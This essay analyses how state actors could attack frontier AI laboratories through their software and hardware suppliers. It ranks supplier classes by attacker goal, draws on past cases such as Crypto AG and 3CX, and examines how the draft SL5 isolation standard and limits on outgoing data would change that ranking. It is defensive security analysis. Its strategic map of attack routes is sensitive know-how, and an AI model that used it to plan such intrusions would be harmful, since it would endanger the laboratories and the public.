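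Russia's NotPetya attack is the clearest exception to the ranking, which puts drivers and firmware first for open disruption. In 2017, Sandworm put destructive code into an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The code spread by itself far beyond Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to the Atlantic Council. Because the code could move between machines, Sandworm did not need a product with deep access. The same attack might never reach a laboratory's training servers if they are on a separate network, but drivers and firmware lose much of their advantage if the servers share a network with the offices.

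The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid fits the ranking somewhat better. The attackers cut off power to 225,000 customers and damaged firmware in the process, which shows what such damage can achieve. But the power companies had already installed that firmware, so the case isn't evidence that a state would go through the manufacturer.

China's operations have mainly aimed to collect information. All 11 in the Atlantic Council's dataset extracted data or could have done so, and eight targeted companies and their users. Most went through updates, whereas the ranking for insights puts developer SaaS first. Silk Typhoon and Storm-0558 fit the ranking better because both used stolen keys to reach data in online services. Attackers may have shifted towards these services mainly because victims have moved more of their data there since 2011.

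The American cases are the closest match for firmware. The Equation Group, which researchers link to the United States, installed altered firmware on hard disks and infected about 500 devices. The Atlantic Council argues that legal review makes American operations more restrained than those of several other states. That could explain the small number of infections, but so could a wish to avoid discovery. Investigators may also have found only some of the infected devices.

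### A supplier owned by two intelligence agencies

Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines, gave its owners access for far longer than any intrusion described so far. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the purchase to June 12, 1970, when the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, each took half the shares. The CIA became sole owner on June 30, 1994, and the company went into liquidation in 2018. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 governments.

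Ownership gave the agencies control over much more than the product. According to the Daily Herald, the CIA and the NSA worked with their German partners to oversee hiring, design the technology, weaken its algorithms and direct its sales. The machines never had to send anything to the CIA, because the agencies intercepted and decoded the encrypted messages that customers sent. Firmware ranks low for stealing weights because it often has no way to send them out, a problem Crypto AG's owners did not face.

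The agencies did have to manage the company's staff. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto engineer, had visited Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the machines' weaknesses without permission, which temporarily ended the agencies' access. The chief executive fired him. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that the CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll and quiet.

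*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarises a parliamentary inquiry which found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known of the ownership since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications but did not inform the responsible minister. Full exposure came in 2020 from documents that the National Security Archive describes as a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. Earlier suspicion had not been enough to close the company. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) points out that people had long known Crypto AG was building backdoors for the Americans, and that only the details were new.

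The Crypto AG operation supports giving a high rank for lasting access to products that few people inspect. It also points to a factor the ranking leaves out, which is how hard it would be to buy the supplier in secret. A foreign state could hardly do this with NVIDIA or Microsoft, but it might be able to with a small company that writes firmware for a server component. An intruder at such a company could lose access in a single clean-up, but an owner could prevent the clean-up.

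### One compromised supplier led to another

The 3CX attack began with X_Trader, a specialist program for futures traders that Trading Technologies had stopped supporting in April 2020. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that North Korean attackers signed a tampered version with the company's certificate in November 2021 and placed it on the company's website. Only 97 people downloaded it.

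One of them worked for 3CX, which makes software for calls and video meetings. He installed X_Trader on his personal computer, and the attackers took his work credentials from it. These gave them administrator access to 3CX's network, where they reached the servers that build its Windows and Mac programs. More than 600,000 organisations used 3CX's software. The attackers chose which of the infected customers to pursue, and MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) lists cryptocurrency and defence companies among them.

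Mandiant, which investigated, said this was the first time it had found firm evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. Trading Technologies objected to the description because it had never supplied 3CX, and it could not explain why a 3CX employee would want the program. The objection is partly valid, because an assessment of 3CX's suppliers would not have listed Trading Technologies. Software on an employee's own computer may likewise expose a laboratory, even if neither the laboratory nor its suppliers chose it.

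The tampered X_Trader also attracted much less attention than the tampered 3CX software. It stayed on the website for about nine months. Google's researchers discovered in February 2022 that the attackers had compromised the site, but apparently did not notice the program. Customers began downloading the tampered 3CX software in March 2023, and security companies exposed it by the end of that month. This roughly fits the idea that the risk of discovery rises with the number of customers, though the attackers also had more to do on 3CX customers' machines, which may have made them easier to detect.

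The attackers gained little from their wide reach. As of April 2023, Mandiant had seen no sign that they had made money from these intrusions before they were discovered.

### Three explanations for the same record

States may use the easiest route that works. Silk Typhoon logged in with passwords that employees had left in public GitHub repositories, although it had zero-days for other operations. After Microsoft cancelled Storm-0558's signing key, the group turned to phishing. The North Korean group behind the Axios attack deceived a maintainer and needed no flaw in the code. If groups with access to better tools keep choosing simple ones, they are probably saving effort. Even the SolarWinds attackers' two years of work may have been the easiest way into many well-guarded government networks at once.

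Almost any successful attack can be made to fit this explanation, because any route that worked was adequate and outsiders cannot tell which routes requiring fewer resources were available to the attacker. The explanation can be tested only if someone who does not know which route the attacker chose estimates the resources each route would have required.

Another possibility is that states save their deepest routes for the targets they value most, even when they could use them more widely. Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, used a sophisticated mathematical attack to forge Microsoft certificates and pose as a Microsoft update. Its makers could presumably have infected far more computers, but investigators believed it had reached only about 1,000, many of them in Iran. The Equation Group used its disk firmware on about 500 devices. In the Dragonfly 2.0 campaign, Russian attackers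 reached controls that could have cut off electricity in the United States, but the Atlantic Council reports no blackout there. These cases resemble the policy in Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which a state holds back a capability until the stakes are high enough.

A state has reason to ration a capability only when each use endangers it. Crypto AG is therefore not a counterexample, even though the agencies used a deep route against more than 120 governments, including friendly ones. Decoding another country's messages left no trace on the machines, so it hardly increased the risk of discovery. The small numbers for Flame and the Equation Group are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because investigators may have missed some cases.

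Opportunity may explain the choice of supplier better than either of these, because a group that attacks many places at once will sometimes get into a valuable supplier it did not choose. Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon "opportunistic" because the group scans the internet for vulnerable equipment and moves quickly when it finds some. The North Korean attackers are unlikely to have planned to enter 3CX through an employee's copy of a discontinued trading program. Storm-0558 may have reached Microsoft through an engineer at a company that Microsoft later bought.

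Once they have access, attackers often seem to act much more deliberately. The 3CX attackers picked particular customers, and the ShadowHammer attackers had a list of target addresses before they released anything. The Notepad++ attackers searched the hosting company's customers specifically for Notepad++. Opportunity therefore probably has the most influence on how a state first gets in, while the state's goals have more influence on what it does with the access. If so, the ranking is a better guide to which access a state would keep and exploit than to which supplier it would break into first.

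Comparing attacks by the same group would help separate the three explanations. If the group uses deeper routes only against better-defended targets of equal value, it is probably choosing the easiest route that will work. If it uses them only against more valuable targets with equal defences, it is probably keeping them in reserve. If it is acting on opportunity, its attacks would come soon after it found a new flaw or leaked password, with little regard to who the supplier's customers were.

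Failed attempts would be even more informative. If a state with a foothold at a firmware maker fails to reach a minor target by phishing, and gives up rather than use the foothold, it is protecting the foothold. But investigators rarely learn what an attacker held and left unused, and they often don't know how the attacker got in. ENISA found that in 66 percent of cases the supplier did not know or did not disclose how the attackers had compromised it, while fewer than 9 percent of the customers did not know how they had been attacked. A leaked planning document, like the CIA's history of Crypto AG, could settle more than another dozen reports on malicious code would.

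### Operations missing from the record

An operation enters a collection of state attacks only if someone discovers it, traces it to a supplier, publishes the case and attributes it to a state. Suppose the chances of these four steps are 80, 90, 90 and 50 percent for an attack through a framework, and 5, 50, 50 and 30 percent for one through firmware. These figures are invented, but they show how the differences at each step multiply. About 32 percent of the framework attacks would enter the collection, and under 0.4 percent of the firmware attacks. If states used both equally often, the collection would contain about 86 framework attacks for each firmware attack.

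The bias also affects the record of cloud and framework attacks. A cloud provider can decide how much to disclose about an intrusion into its control plane. The average framework attack may look shorter than it is, because attacks that stay hidden for years are missing from the record. The Atlantic Council describes its figures as a lower bound and says they understate attacks by countries that researchers watch less closely. Recent operations are also harder to attribute. Of the ten cases that ENISA counted as unattributed, seven had happened in the previous seven months.

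Small operations sometimes become known only because a larger one fails. The typo-crypto attack drew few downloads, and AWS thinks the group was testing methods it later used elsewhere. Nobody publicly connected the attack with North Korea until more than a year later, when Amazon investigated the Axios attack and found a link to an old internet domain. If the group had stopped after typo-crypto, that attack might never have been linked to North Korea.

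Many of RAND's national-security experts said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, which is still the best evidence that much is missing from the public record. Their statement does not identify the routes those attacks used, which may have been mostly direct break-ins or recruited insiders. The experts could only know of attacks that somebody had discovered or taken part in, so the interviews are better evidence of secrecy after discovery than of operations that nobody has noticed.

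The lack of public reports is evidence against hidden firmware attacks, though weak evidence when detection is poor, so it would be a mistake to fill the gap with imagined ones. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that states have carried out 50 firmware attacks or only two, and that each has a 1 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of seeing no reports is 61 percent if there were 50 and 98 percent if there were two. After seeing none, the analyst should lower the probability of 50 attacks from 50 to 38 percent. If each attack had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, that probability would fall to about one in 45,000.

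Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one security company finds 20 operations and another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The method assumes that the companies search independently and that every operation has a similar chance of being on each list. If neither company examines firmware, the estimate will leave out firmware attacks no matter how long the lists grow.

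## How stronger laboratory defences change the order

The ranking assumes that laboratories have roughly their present defences. It would change for a laboratory that had disconnected its important machines from the outside world, because cloud control planes and developer SaaS reach a customer only over a network.

This section compares two hypothetical laboratories. The connected laboratory rents its machines from public clouds, keeps its main private code with an outside service and installs public framework releases after testing them. The isolated laboratory follows the draft SL5 standard of March 2026. Today's laboratories are closer to the connected one. In the talk *Security*, speaking as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing Level 2 of RAND's five-level scale or moving into Level 3, which should stop criminal groups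 and insiders. Her estimate was informal and is more than a year old.

A laboratory can improve its defences without disconnecting anything. The controls in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) include fixing every software dependency at one version and checking it against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers would also sign the partly trained models they save, so that nobody could swap one unnoticed. These checks catch files altered after the laboratory chose them but miss files that were already malicious, so they change the order of suppliers little.

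### What the draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft to supplement the US government's main catalogue of security controls. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. The most important measure is a network with no outside connections, on which the laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its models. The network may cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's device does not expose the traffic.

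Inside this network, separate "weight enclaves" contain every system that works directly with the weights, including those that train and run the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and the laboratory must test and sign every program before it runs there. Elsewhere in the network, people and models can try out less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments.

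Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an attacker controls the software inside. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The laboratory also keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. The inventory does not stop attacks by itself, but it gives the laboratory a reason to examine its chip maker before its accounting software supplier. It identifies suppliers by their contracts, so it misses most open-source packages, which usually come without one. A continuously updated list of software components, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their measures against OC4 operations, would fill much of this gap.

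### What the measures do to each class

Disconnection removes most of the access an attacker could gain through developer SaaS. If the laboratory keeps its private code, test results and internal messages on its own network, an intruder at an online repository finds little of value, and stolen passwords for outside services don't give access to anything important. But the laboratory still needs a repository and a chat program, and it will probably use another company's software for both. It then has to bring that software inside, as it does with a framework.

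Cloud control planes lose reach and privilege because they cannot copy storage they have no connection to. The isolated laboratory needs its own software to start machines and grant permissions, and that software will probably have a supplier too.

Drivers, firmware and frameworks keep their reach because the chips and the training code depend on them. Under the draft, a laboratory can rewrite a critical component if its supplier poses an unacceptable risk, but few laboratories would want to rewrite PyTorch or a chip driver.

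For frameworks, the measures mainly make discovery more likely. An enclave contains only the software it needs, and the laboratory tests all of it before signing it. A malicious release like the Axios one in March 2026, which was online for about three hours, would be removed long before the tests ended. A change that stayed hidden in the source code for months might pass them, and the laboratory would then sign the tampered code itself.

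A driver keeps most of its privilege on current chips, because even NVIDIA's Blackwell does not control its own isolation. If chips did control their own isolation, as the draft requires, the driver would have less privilege and firmware would become a better target than the driver.

For firmware, the draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, for example with X-rays or electrical tests. The laboratory would also test a sample of its AI chips to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. Inspection makes the laboratory more likely to discover parts altered on the way from the factory. It helps much less against tampering with the manufacturer's official firmware.

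Isolation also makes all three products harder to exploit because the attacker cannot control them remotely. The SolarWinds attackers could do nothing with copies of Orion on servers without internet access. Against an isolated laboratory, an attacker would have to write instructions in advance for a network he had probably never seen. He could change them only through a later update, which the laboratory would first have to test and install. This is a particular problem for a state that wants to save a shutdown for a crisis, because it would have to choose the date or the triggering condition beforehand.

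The table gives each class's rank for the connected laboratory, then its rank for the isolated one. The first rank comes from the earlier ranking, and the second is a judgement based on the draft.

| Class | Model weights | Algorithmic insights | Lasting access | Open disruption | Quiet sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control plane | 1 → 4–5 | 2–3 → 4–5 | 1–3 → 4–5 | 2–3 → 4–5 | 3–5 → 4–5 |
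| Developer SaaS | 2–4 → 4–5 | 1 → 4–5 | 1–3 → 4–5 | 5 → 4–5 | 2–4 → 4–5 |
| Framework | 2–4 → 2–3 | 2–3 → 1 | 4–5 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 1–3 → 1–3 |
| Driver | 2–4 → 1–2 | 4–5 → 2–3 | 2–4 → 1–2 | 1–2 → 1–2 | 1–3 → 1–3 |
| Firmware | 4–5 → 1–3 | 4–5 → 2–3 | 1–3 → 1–2 | 1–2 → 1–2 | 2–4 → 1–3 |

Each rank compares suppliers for one laboratory only, so the top-ranked supplier for attacking the isolated laboratory may still offer a worse chance of success than the bottom-ranked supplier for attacking the connected laboratory. Confidence in the second set of ranks is low because no laboratory is publicly known to have implemented the draft.

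Firmware moves up the ranking for stealing model weights because its main handicap, the difficulty of sending data out, now applies to every class of supplier. Frameworks rank first for stealing insights because they run on the part of the network where engineers experiment under the looser rules, although an attacker can also get an insight from an insider who remembers it, without going through a supplier.

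### A limit on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the outgoing limit open, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that at most 250,000 bits a second can leave the enclave. Copying the weights would take:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 64,000,000 seconds

Stealing the weights would take about 741 days, even if the thief uses the entire limit and nobody notices. The model would probably be out of date by then. If he can shrink the weights to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, the theft takes only about 185 days. The laboratory should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

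A 20-kilobyte description of a training method would leave the enclave in 0.64 seconds. It would still have to get out of the laboratory's network, but an employee could memorise it. Sabotage doesn't require any data to leave. A state that can no longer copy the weights may therefore switch to stealing training methods or to sabotage, instead of looking for another supplier.

The limit also restricts the laboratory's own work. If a token of text takes up about four bytes, 250,000 bits a second is about 7,800 tokens a second, enough for about 156 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each. A laboratory that used thousands of copies for research would need more bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combining results, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. But moving more systems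 inside would bring in more suppliers' software for the laboratory to check. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

### Where to spend first

An attacker who finds his first choice of route blocked will take the next best one. A defender can therefore judge each expense by how much it lowers the value of the attacker's best remaining option, and blocking the first choice may not be the best place to start.

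Suppose the connected laboratory wants to protect its weights and can afford one of three measures. It can strengthen its cloud accounts, replace its long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, or move the weights into an enclave. The table uses invented figures to show what each route would be worth to the attacker after each measure.

| Route | No measure | Stronger cloud accounts | Short-lived credentials | Weight enclave |
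|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control plane | 50 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| Developer SaaS | 46 | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| Framework | 30 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Insider | 28 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| Driver | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Best remaining option | 50 | 46 | 50 | 22 |

Strengthening the cloud accounts almost closes the attacker's favourite route, but it lowers the value of his best option by only 4 because developer SaaS is nearly as good. Short-lived credentials alone don't lower it at all. The enclave lowers it by 28 because it makes every route worse. An enclave would certainly be more expensive than either of the other measures, but it would still be the better choice if it cost as much as both together, since those two would leave him a framework attack worth 30.

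Once the enclave exists, further spending on the cloud accounts would achieve nothing, because the attacker's best option is now an insider. If better vetting and supervision reduced the value of an insider from 22 to 10, the attacker's best option would be a framework attack, worth 12.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker knows the defences and can choose freely, but past operations suggest that states often get in wherever they find an opening. If the attacker were equally likely to end up on any of the five routes, the average value would be 34.8 without any measure, 27.8 with stronger cloud accounts, 27.6 with short-lived credentials and 10.4 with the enclave. Short-lived credentials, which were useless against an attacker who could choose, would then lower the average slightly more than stronger cloud accounts.

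The laboratory would have to repeat the calculation for each of the attacker's goals it wants to block. Limiting how much data can leave an enclave does not stop a driver from introducing errors into training, so a laboratory more worried about sabotage than theft might first pay for independent checks of its results.

### What laboratories, suppliers and governments can do

A laboratory decides what to connect, which software to allow and how long to test it. It can also write security requirements into its contracts, and the draft would require its direct suppliers to pass these on to their subcontractors. But it usually cannot read a driver's full source code or add a protection to a chip it has already bought.

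Only the suppliers can protect the systems that build and sign their products. Chip makers have to add hardware protections before they finalise a design, so Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to state their requirements at that stage. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that the ready-compiled programs that come with AI chips may contain compromised code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include one remedy in their OC4 measures, the reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. An independent builder could then detect tampering like that at SolarWinds, where the intruders altered the finished program but not its source code. The supplier would have to show its source code to at least one trusted outsider.

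Governments can take defensive measures that individual companies lack the authority or information to take. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that US agencies, including the NSA and CISA, develop methods for auditing AI companies' source code and compiled programs and share those methods with the companies. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned attacks. The Commerce Department would map the AI supply chain down to individual components and identify those with only one source. An attacker who obtained this map would have much of the information needed to rank the suppliers.

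Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies will not invest enough in security on their own. A backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends much more on security than its rivals may also fall behind them, though this problem is smaller if all the laboratories accept the same requirements. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that responsibility is hard to assign when so many organisations supply parts of one AI system.

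### Cost, speed and feasibility

Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at Security Level 5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government own them and start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. There are running costs too. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a laboratory loses expensive computing time when it stops its machines to contain an attack. It also warns that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

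The objection about research speed comes partly from people who want stronger security. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that government security clearances take too long for the AI industry. For insights that need protection from OC5 operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were costly and necessary for strong protection, but disagreed about whether they were worth it for a particular organisation.

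In reply, the standard's supporters argue for preparing the measures now and using them only if necessary. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a target of three to six months. Nevo argues that developing this option does not in itself slow AI progress. The draft's looser rules outside the enclaves are meant to keep experiments moving even after activation.

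This reply is weaker for attacks through suppliers than for most other threats. If a state tampers with a server's firmware in 2027 and the laboratory disconnects its network in 2028, the tampered firmware will be inside the isolated network with the models. The state would find it harder to send data out, but could still carry out sabotage planned in advance. Laboratories therefore have reason to start the supplier inventory, the hardware inspections and the software records long before they need full isolation. These steps would probably disrupt research much less than isolation would.

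The draft says that some of its requirements may not be feasible. It leaves open whether chips with the required protections will be available in time, whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether even two encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state. If such links can't be secured, training one model across several sites may become impractical. The draft also requires laboratories to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but acknowledges that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

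In 2025 Thiergart also called it an open question whether a laboratory could still serve models to users under SL5. The public cannot reach any part of the network in the draft. This restriction is easier to accept because Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that can automate AI research to produce more value through use inside the laboratory than through customers. But if the laboratory also served the model to customers from a public cloud, a thief could try to steal that copy, and the ranking for the connected laboratory would apply.

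The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems can automate AI research. Laboratories may by then have adopted only some of the measures. If a laboratory had moved its weights into an enclave but left its code and discussions with outside services, an attacker would rank its suppliers as it would for an isolated laboratory when seeking weights, and as it would for a connected laboratory when seeking insights.
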